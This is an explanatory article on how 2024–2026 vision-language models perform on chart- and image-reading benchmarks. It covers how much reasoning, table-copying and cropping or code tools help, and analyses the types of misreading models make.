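Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a newsletter article from June 2026, ranks the companies differently. Its author tested models on simple image tasks in 2024 and 2025, and they had trouble reading an analogue clock or counting the items in a picture. In the new round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many problems that the best models of 2025 had failed, but Google's Gemini models did not.

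The author was still unimpressed with the two leaders and compared their grasp of geometry to that of young children. He thought models might need a different design to outperform people at such tasks. Qwen3.5's gains on BlindTest weaken that argument, but its much lower scores on BabyVision fit it.

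## What longer reasoning and image tools add

Some of the highest scores of 2026 came from models that had help. Common kinds of help are writing out the reasoning before answering, copying the chart into a table, and using tools that crop, enlarge and measure the image. On Chartography, for example, tools doubled Claude Fable 5.1's score.

### Which mistakes each aid can correct

Writing out steps mainly prevents reasoning errors. Suppose a model is asked how many more passengers the North ferry line carried in summer than in winter. If it answers at once, it has to find two bars, read both and subtract before it produces its first word. If it first writes "summer 70, winter 40", it then only has to subtract. The model can also use the image vectors again at every step, but they stay the same, so longer reasoning cannot restore a detail that the vision encoder lost.

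Copying the chart into a table makes the model match every mark to its label before it answers the question. This guards against skipping a bar or using the wrong one, but any misread value carries over into the answer.

Cropping lets a model recover detail that is lost when an image is shrunk. In the earlier example of a shrunken 6000 × 6000 image, a 20-pixel axis label was about 5 pixels high when it reached the model. If the model crops a region of 1500 × 1500 pixels from the original, the label keeps its full height. The model can also use code to find the pixel row where a bar ends and calculate the value from the axis instead of estimating it, provided the code measures the right bar.

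### Reasoning with and without the right facts

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CURV*, separated the effects of perception and reasoning in a small experiment. They tested GPT-4o on 60 random questions from CharXiv, the benchmark of figures from research papers, under four conditions. The model either answered directly or reasoned first, and it was given either the figure alone or the figure with human-annotated visual facts.

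| | Figure only | Figure and annotated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 43.33% | 61.67% |
| Reason first | 53.33% | 86.67% |

Reasoning added 10 points when GPT-4o had to read the figure itself and 25 points when it was given the facts. The facts alone added 18 points, so the two aids together added 43. Many of the questions evidently need both a correct reading and several steps of inference, so fixing only one still leaves a wrong answer.

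When GPT-4o reasoned from the figure alone, it got 28 questions wrong, 17 from misreading the figure, 6 from faulty reasoning and 5 from failing to put correct pieces together. In one CharXiv example, it estimated a point just above zero at about 0.105. When it had the facts but answered directly, 18 of its 23 errors were reasoning errors. So once a model reasons, misreading is the larger obstacle on these questions. This fits BlindTest, where the questions need almost no inference and "slow-thinking" models did no better than others.

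With only 60 questions, the 10-point gain from reasoning alone amounts to six answers and could be luck. The gain from both aids, 26 more correct answers, is too large to be luck. The annotated facts may also have spared the model some of the reasoning, because if people wrote down only what a question needed, it no longer had to work out what mattered. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and Claude Mythos 5 without tools did about as well on CharXiv's reasoning questions as GPT-4o did with both aids.

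Guo and colleagues then trained small models to draw a box at each step around the part of the chart they were reasoning about, which the system highlighted for the next step. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 54.2% to 69.9% on simple charts the researchers generated, and by about 3 to 4 points on four public chart benchmarks.

These gains came when the trained model answered without drawing boxes. When it had to draw one at every step, it got only 52% of a sample of the simple questions right. The researchers found that a misplaced box early on led the model to look in the wrong part of the chart in later steps. Practice at locating things seems to have improved the model's reading, while drawing boxes as it answered gave it more chances to go wrong.

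### Copying the chart into a table

Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, tried the table method on the VLAT, the multiple-choice test of chart reading. Their prompt sets four tasks:

1. List all the numbers on both axes and put every data point into a table.
2. Sort the table from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Check each value in the table against the chart and correct any mistakes.
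4. Answer from the corrected table only, comparing the values one by one with the value in question.

With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, answered 51 of the 53 questions correctly. After the correction for guessing, it scored 50.17, compared with a human average of 28.82. GPT-4.5 scored 34.33 and Gemini 2.0 Pro 33.50.

On the original VLAT, the researchers used only the structured prompt, so these results don't show how much it contributed. They compared it with a plain prompt on a version of the test with new data and new answers:

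| Model | Plain prompt | Charts-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.89 | 49.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 37.72 | 42.78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 23.50 | 35.67 |

Claude already scored well above the human average with the plain prompt, so slightly more than half of its lead came from the model and the rest from the change of prompt. Its similar scores on the old and new charts suggest that it did not rely on memorised answers. Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o less. It scored 24.89 on the original test, about 5 points higher than in Bendeck and Stasko's test but still below the average person.

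The prompt helped most with reading exact values. On the new charts, Claude's accuracy at retrieving a value rose from 77% to 100%. In pilot tests, removing the instruction to make a table lowered accuracy by 18%, and the checking step raised it by 14%. But the prompt made both GPT-4.5 and Gemini less accurate on treemaps, perhaps because nested rectangles are hard to put into a sorted list.

The fourth task suits the VLAT unusually well because the model must mark every value even slightly above or below the reference, as questions such as "How many countries have slower internet than South Korea?" require. The prompt may help less with other kinds of question.

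Das and colleagues also tried it on the 629 questions about bar and line charts that Bendeck and Stasko had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 70% right from the charts alone, more than twice what GPT-4 got without the data. GPT-4 reached 87% when given the true data, so a newer model that made its own table still did worse than an older one with a correct table. Das and colleagues did not test Claude with a plain prompt on these questions, so the improvement over GPT-4 may come mostly from the better model.

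### Cropping, enlarging and measuring

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without tools on 161 life science tasks. Some of the images are charts or diagrams, such as evolutionary trees and plots of cell measurements. Others are photographs, for example of cells or of gels that separate proteins by size. Scientists wrote the questions, and other experts answered them independently to check the answer key.

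In one condition, the model answered from the image and question alone. In the other, it could first write and run code to crop, enlarge or measure the image any number of times. The table shows the average over three attempts per task. All models used the same agent software.

| Model | Image only | With tools | Tokens with tools, relative to image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
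| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

The agent software matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in OpenAI's own Codex.

Tools helped so much because most errors without them were misreadings. A language model classified the errors, and 83–93% of those made by each tested model involved miscounting, picking the wrong value, overlooking something visible or misunderstanding how the figure works. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models often have the scientific knowledge but cannot apply it when they look at the image directly. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from the tools, because the models also generated far more text. But more text did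 not reliably mean a larger gain, as Gemini 3.1 Pro used 285 times as many tokens and gained 14 points, while Kimi K3 used 28 times as many and gained 43.

Enlarging an image cannot fix every mistake. For example, when asked for the smallest group that contains two bacteria on an evolutionary tree, GPT-5.6 Sol relied on how close the names were on the page instead of following the branches to where they join.

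Small models seem to gain less from tools or, like GLM-4.6V, nothing. Guo and colleagues tested two tool-using systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated charts. These scored 56.6% and 58.4% on the simple questions, slightly above the plain model's 54.2%. On harder questions about single charts, one of them scored 24.4%, below the plain model's 28.7%. A model has to choose the right region and then read it correctly to gain from a crop.

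### More inspection does not always help

*VIALS-AA* (2026), published on 6 November by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, tested newer models on the same 161 tasks. Every model had code and image tools and attempted each task three times. A task counted as solved only if all three answers were right, which is stricter than averaging the attempts.

Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, or 103 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% all three times. In the August tests without tools, no model solved more than 17% of the tasks all three times.

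Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher. Stronger models tended to use fewer calls, perhaps because a model that reads an image well at first sight has less to check. Inspection may still help, since a comparison between models can't show how any one of them would perform if it inspected less.

In one task, the model had to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate its molecular weight. The spot is faint, and a printed "22" with an arrow marks it. Vertical position on a gel works like a logarithmic axis, and a set of proteins with known weights, called the ladder, serves as the tick labels.

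GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times and gave the right answer, 40–50 kilodaltons, after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reached the right answer, after 18 turns, by measuring the positions of the ladder bands and calculating weights of about 53 kilodaltons for the printed label, 49.7 for the tip of the arrow and 48.7 for the spot.

Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and looked at 20 images, adding grids and reference lines to some, but it answered 50–70. It appears to have measured the label and the arrow instead of the spot. Its extra checks made the measurement more precise but did not correct what it was measuring.

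### Why writing code does not replace looking

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test made up of tasks that take more than one look. It has 85 pictures, five for each of 17 tasks. In some tasks, the model has to find and count everything of one kind, such as separate regions or closed loops in a tangle. In others, it has to follow a curve, a maze or a chain of arrows, or compare shapes in different parts of the picture.

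Following a curve past labelled points is much like following an edge through a network diagram, though none of the pictures is a chart. A program draws each picture, so the exact answer is known, and an image generator then turns it into a realistic scene. For example, a tangle of curves becomes ropes, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. The generator could have changed the answer by accident, but three people averaged 96.1%, so this can't have happened often.

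GPT-5.5 did best of the models that worked without tools, getting 9 of the 85 pictures right (10.6%). It scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. An answer had to be exactly right, so a count that was off by one earned nothing, but many errors were much larger. When the models had to list what a curve passes, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none completed a list correctly.

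More reasoning barely helped. The researchers varied the reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much text a model can generate for itself before it answers. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per picture rose almost a hundredfold. More reasoning made it worse at two tasks that ask which parts of a pair of panels differ. With no reasoning, it missed 73% of the real differences. From the medium setting upwards, it missed all of them because it nearly always answered that there were none.

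The researchers then let three coding agents write their own image-analysis programs. The Claude Fable 5 agent solved 50.6% of the pictures, the GPT-5.5 agent 37.6% and the Claude Opus 4.8 agent 24.7%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and search for copies. On the 25 pictures that require following a path, the Fable agent solved 10, the Opus agent 3 and the GPT-5.5 agent 1. No agent ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

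In some cases the programs could not cope with realistic textures. One task asks for the number of enclosed areas in a drawing of joined lines. For a connected drawing there is a shortcut:

enclosed areas = edges − nodes + 1.

The drawing had 68 nodes and 77 edges, so the correct answer was 10. The drawing was shown on a cobbled surface, and the GPT-5.5 agent's program, which separated the lines from the background by colour, also picked up the texture of the stones. The program counted 56 nodes and 67 edges, so the agent answered 12 even though it used the right formula.

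The agents also failed to notice such mistakes. In a hedge maze, a Claude agent's program mistook a shadowed piece of hedge for a path and joined two openings that were not connected. The agent drew the route over the picture, looked at it and accepted it. Agents viewed an average of 18 to 26 images per picture, so they had plenty of chances to check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs good perception to tell when its code is wrong. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per picture, while people needed about half a minute.

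Code should work better on charts than on realistic images, because most charts have flat colours, sharp edges and no shadows. Zhang and colleagues chose realistic images partly because ordinary image-analysis programs struggle with them, so the agents' scores are a better guide to scanned or photographed figures than to charts exported from a spreadsheet. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which may do better.

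## What recent models still misread

Cropping and measuring should help most on clean charts with flat colours. Chartography, a set of 100 professional charts that Surge AI launched in July 2026, is one way to test this. Garre and colleagues also examined how the models failed.

### Charts from working practice

Clinicians, engineers, scientists and finance professionals wrote the tasks, each pairing a chart from their own field with a question of the kind they answer at work. Engineering accounts for 34 tasks, science and general technical subjects for 32, manufacturing for 14, and healthcare and finance for 10 each. The experts made 19 of the charts themselves and took the rest from public sources such as Wikimedia and US government agencies.

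Many of these chart types rarely appear in older benchmarks. A Sankey diagram shows flows, such as materials through a factory, as bands whose width represents the amount. A wind rose has a spoke for each compass direction. The length of the spoke shows how often the wind blows from that direction, and its coloured segments show different speeds. A Kaplan–Meier curve steps downwards over time to show what share of a group of patients is still alive. The set also includes contour maps, candlestick charts of share prices and three-dimensional surface plots.

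With each question, the expert submitted the answer, every reading and calculation needed to reach it, and an acceptable range for anything a reader has to estimate by eye. Three other experts then checked the task. Of the 100 answers, 51 have such a range. Another 25 are exact numbers, which a reader can usually find without estimating, and 24 are names, sets or rankings.

### Scores and reasoning effort

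Garre and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers, 12 of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 30 configurations. Each configuration answered every question 20 times without tools, and its score is the percentage of its 2,000 answers that were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 45.0%, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest, at 9.0%. The table shows some of the models tested at two levels.

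| Model | Default effort | Raised effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 15.9% |

Raising the effort improved the scores of 11 of the 12 models, with a median gain of 4.5 points across all 12. GPT-5.4's score more than doubled, while Grok 4.5's fell slightly. Spending more did not reliably improve scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested at a single setting, came third with 35.9% at a fraction of the cost of most competitors. Some models generated over 20,000 tokens per answer and still scored lower than cheaper ones.

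Garre and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to misreadings that further reasoning cannot repair. In the reasoning they reviewed, a model that had misread a value often reworked the steps that followed from it instead of rereading the chart. This fits the small effect of reasoning effort on ActiveVision, but it is probably only part of the explanation, because a gain of 15 points is hard to explain if longer reasoning only improves the steps after the reading. Some models may also use the extra reasoning to read more carefully, for example by working out the tick spacing before they estimate a value.

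The published margins of error, about 1 point either way, reflect how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same 100 questions. On a different 100 questions of the same kind, a model that scored 45% could plausibly score up to 10 points higher or lower. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all of them answered the same questions.

### The same charts with tools

Anthropic ran the same tasks with and without tools (an image cropper and an environment for running code), with all the models at maximum effort. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and those for the two Fable models are in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

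| Model | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without tools are within 2 points of those that Garre and colleagues measured, so the test gives similar results when different groups run it.

Fable 5.1 solved 86% of the tasks when it could use tools to crop images and run code. These tools add no knowledge of medicine or engineering, so the model must already have known the formulas and conventions needed for most of the tasks it failed without them. On those tasks, it lacked an accurate reading of the chart. This result is stronger evidence that perception is the main obstacle than a model's written reasoning is, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

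Most of the gain likely comes from enlarging crops, which spreads the same detail over more vectors, and from using code, which can locate the end of a bar or curve to the pixel. Most of it can't come from undoing the shrinking of large images, because the median chart in the set is 990 pixels wide and has 0.66 million pixels in total, small enough to reach current Claude models at full size.

Tools make much less difference when the information is mostly text. GDP.pdf, another Surge AI test, has 100 tasks on professional documents such as dosage tables, contracts and quarterly reports. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them. Of the four models in the table, Opus 4.8 gained the most from tools, 7 points, compared with its gain of 58 points on Chartography. GDP.pdf gives partial credit, so scores on the two tests are not comparable,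 but the difference in the gains is large.

Newer models have narrowed the gap without outside help. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% on Chartography, probably without tools, so it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Models trained after July could have learned the published answers, but Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its gain over Fable 5.

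### How the readings go wrong

Garre and colleagues sorted the July models' failures into five types but did not count how many fell into each, so their examples don't show how common each type is.

Models overlook thin, faint or overlapping marks. On one Sankey diagram, every model failed the task because it found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner flows beside it. The example doesn't show whether the vision encoder lost the thin flows or the models stopped at the most obvious one.

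The result was similar for a question about a wind rose. The task was to find the three directions from which winds above 8.5 metres per second blew for the longest time. A reader has to add up the outer segments of each spoke, which start at different distances from the centre, like the segments of a stacked bar. The right answer is south, south-southwest and west. One model answered south, south-southwest and southwest, although strong winds almost never came from the southwest. The model seems to have used only the lower left of the chart.

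A model also often finds the right curve but misjudges its position. It may read a peak two gridlines too low or place a town in the contour band next to the correct one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues saw the same failure on simple bar charts. Garre and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model uses the wrong tick interval, treats a logarithmic axis as linear, jumps to the nearest printed label, or gives a more precise value than the chart supports.

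Their example of this failure is weak. The task is to read the median height of four-year-old girls from a growth chart, rounded to the nearest half centimetre. A model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5 cm, just outside the accepted range of 100–101 cm. Garre and colleagues give the correct answer as 101.0 cm, but Surge AI's article about the benchmark gives 100.5 cm. Garre and colleagues also write that a growth chart can be read to within half a centimetre, a tolerance that would include the model's answer if 101.0 cm is correct. The usual 5% rule would have accepted anything from about 96 to 106 cm.

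Models got some of their lowest scores on three-dimensional surface plots. Such a plot shows a curved surface at an angle, so a point's position on the page depends on all three of its coordinates. A trained person reads a value by following the gridlines on the plot's walls and floor. None of the models did this, and their answers were scattered around the true values.

Results on a different task also suggest that models have trouble with depth. In BenchCAD, a model sees several views of a machine part and writes code that rebuilds it. The score is the volume that the original and the copy share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 without tools and 0.84 when it could run its code and compare the result with the images. Much of that gain may come from correcting the code rather than seeing the part better.

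Some failures come from unstated professional rules. Riprap is loose rock that engineers lay where a drainpipe empties, to stop the water from washing the soil away. One task is to find the minimum downstream width of this rock apron for a 48-inch pipe and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second. The chart has a curve for each pipe diameter that gives the length of the apron, but 73 is below the point where the 48-inch curve begins. Engineers then use the lowest value on the curve, here 26 feet. With D for the pipe diameter in feet and L for the length, the width is

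W = D + L = 4 + 26 = 30 feet.

Every model missed the rule about the end of the curve. One model read the length as about 32 feet, used an invented formula, W = 3D + L, and answered 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have put the answer outside the accepted 29–31 feet. Garre and colleagues say that the model extended the curve beyond its end, but doing so at the low end should have given a reading below 26 feet, so the model probably misread the curve as well.

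In the last type of failure, the model chooses the right curve, formula and procedure but misreads one value, and the final answer falls outside the accepted range. Several models made this worse by rounding every intermediate value, even when the question called for precision. Such errors are hard to catch by reading the model's explanation, since nearly every step is right, so the user has to check the values against the chart.

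### Limits of the Chartography scores

Surge AI kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it in a meaningful way. Other models could have solved the same task, so a high score was still possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's 45% therefore probably understates the share of typical professional charts it reads correctly. Surge AI nevertheless presents the gap between scores near 90% on older benchmarks and below 50% on its own as the difference between an impressive demonstration and a dependable system.

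There is also no human score for comparison. The three reviewers confirmed the intended reading of each chart and the acceptable range, but Garre and colleagues report no test in which experts answered the questions blind, under the same rules as the models. Experts would presumably do well on charts from their own fields, but they would lose some points too, judging by the half-centimetre disagreement between Surge AI's own documents.

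The all-or-nothing rule for answers with several parts also lowers the scores. A model that gets each of four parts right 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The rule suits professionals who need the complete answer, but a model with a low score may still read many of the parts correctly.

Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when they find a weakness that more expert examples might fix. It has published the tasks, images and grading code, which lets others check its results.

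### When the charts move

Other recent analyses find a larger share of reasoning errors. *DATAVISTA* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on data videos, which tell a story through animated charts and narration, as many news reports do. The benchmark has 6,775 multiple-choice questions about 961 YouTube videos, at three levels. The lowest level covers reading values, trends and legends, the middle requires combining evidence from several charts or moments, and the highest concerns how the video makes its argument. Some questions have several correct options, and a model has to choose exactly the right set.

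The table shows the scores without subtitles.

| | Reading data | Combining evidence | Understanding the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 66.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 61.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 50.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 42.5% | 56.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 70.0% with the subtitled and unsubtitled runs combined, compared with 91.7% for people. The newer models read data and combine evidence much better than GPT-4o, but they understand the story no better. The story questions themselves may be part of the difficulty, because two people answering the same one agreed only 81% of the time.

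The comparison with people is uneven. The human evaluators watched whole videos with sound, while each model received 50 still frames without audio. For the median video, which lasts about five and a half minutes, that is one frame every 7 seconds, so a chart that appears only briefly may not be in any frame. Xie and colleagues also removed the questions that Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly from the text alone, which makes the remaining ones harder for models in particular.

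Xie and colleagues sorted 120 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers by cause. Reasoning errors made up 42.5%, or 51 answers, nearly as many as perception errors. In the tests of scientific images by Lau and colleagues, the great majority of errors without tools were misreadings. The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Many of the questions about data videos concern causes or the structure of an argument, which a model can get wrong even after reading every chart correctly. Most Chartography tasks require only a short calculation once the reader has the right values. The share of perception errors therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

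### Describing charts and working with them

Models also describe charts, for instance for blind readers, and a description may contain many separate claims. Older grading methods compare the words of a description with those of a reference text. They can give a high score to "B outperforms A" when the chart shows that A outperforms B, because the words are the same.

*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) scores chart descriptions on four measures instead of word matching. Faithfulness is whether the claims agree with the chart, and coverage is whether the description includes the main findings. Informativeness gives more weight to deeper observations than to surface facts, depending on how complex the chart is. Acuity is how well the description uses knowledge of the field to explain the findings. A description that lists every axis label correctly could be faithful but of little use.

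The benchmark pairs 896 charts from research papers with descriptions that average 241 words. Wang and colleagues started from about 303,000 figures and removed simple charts, such as those whose lines all rise together. Their results show weaknesses common to current models.

GPT-5.2 drafted this test's descriptions from the chart images, and a vision-language model judges whether each claim is faithful to the chart. If the judge misreads a thin line or an unlabelled value, it may accept a false claim or reject a true one. Wang and colleagues chose this method because it did best among the four they compared, and they checked the finished pairs by hand. Chartography's judge avoids such misreadings by comparing answers without the chart, but that works only for questions with a definite answer.

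Agents still fall well short when they have to produce a whole piece of work from visual files. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent test has 200 private tasks from ten industries. Agents use files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans to produce slide decks, spreadsheets, reports or marked-up images, and they can run code, view images and search the web. Experts wrote about 70 criteria per task, including basic checks and harder ones designed to separate strong models. The main score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that an agent meets.

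On Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 57%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. The best score on scientific images that month was similar, at 64% on Artificial Analysis' VIALS-AA. An agent can lose points on MKA for a poor spreadsheet or an incomplete report as well as for misreading a drawing, so the 57% is not a measure of perception. But a misread dimension on a schematic would carry over into everything the agent builds from it.
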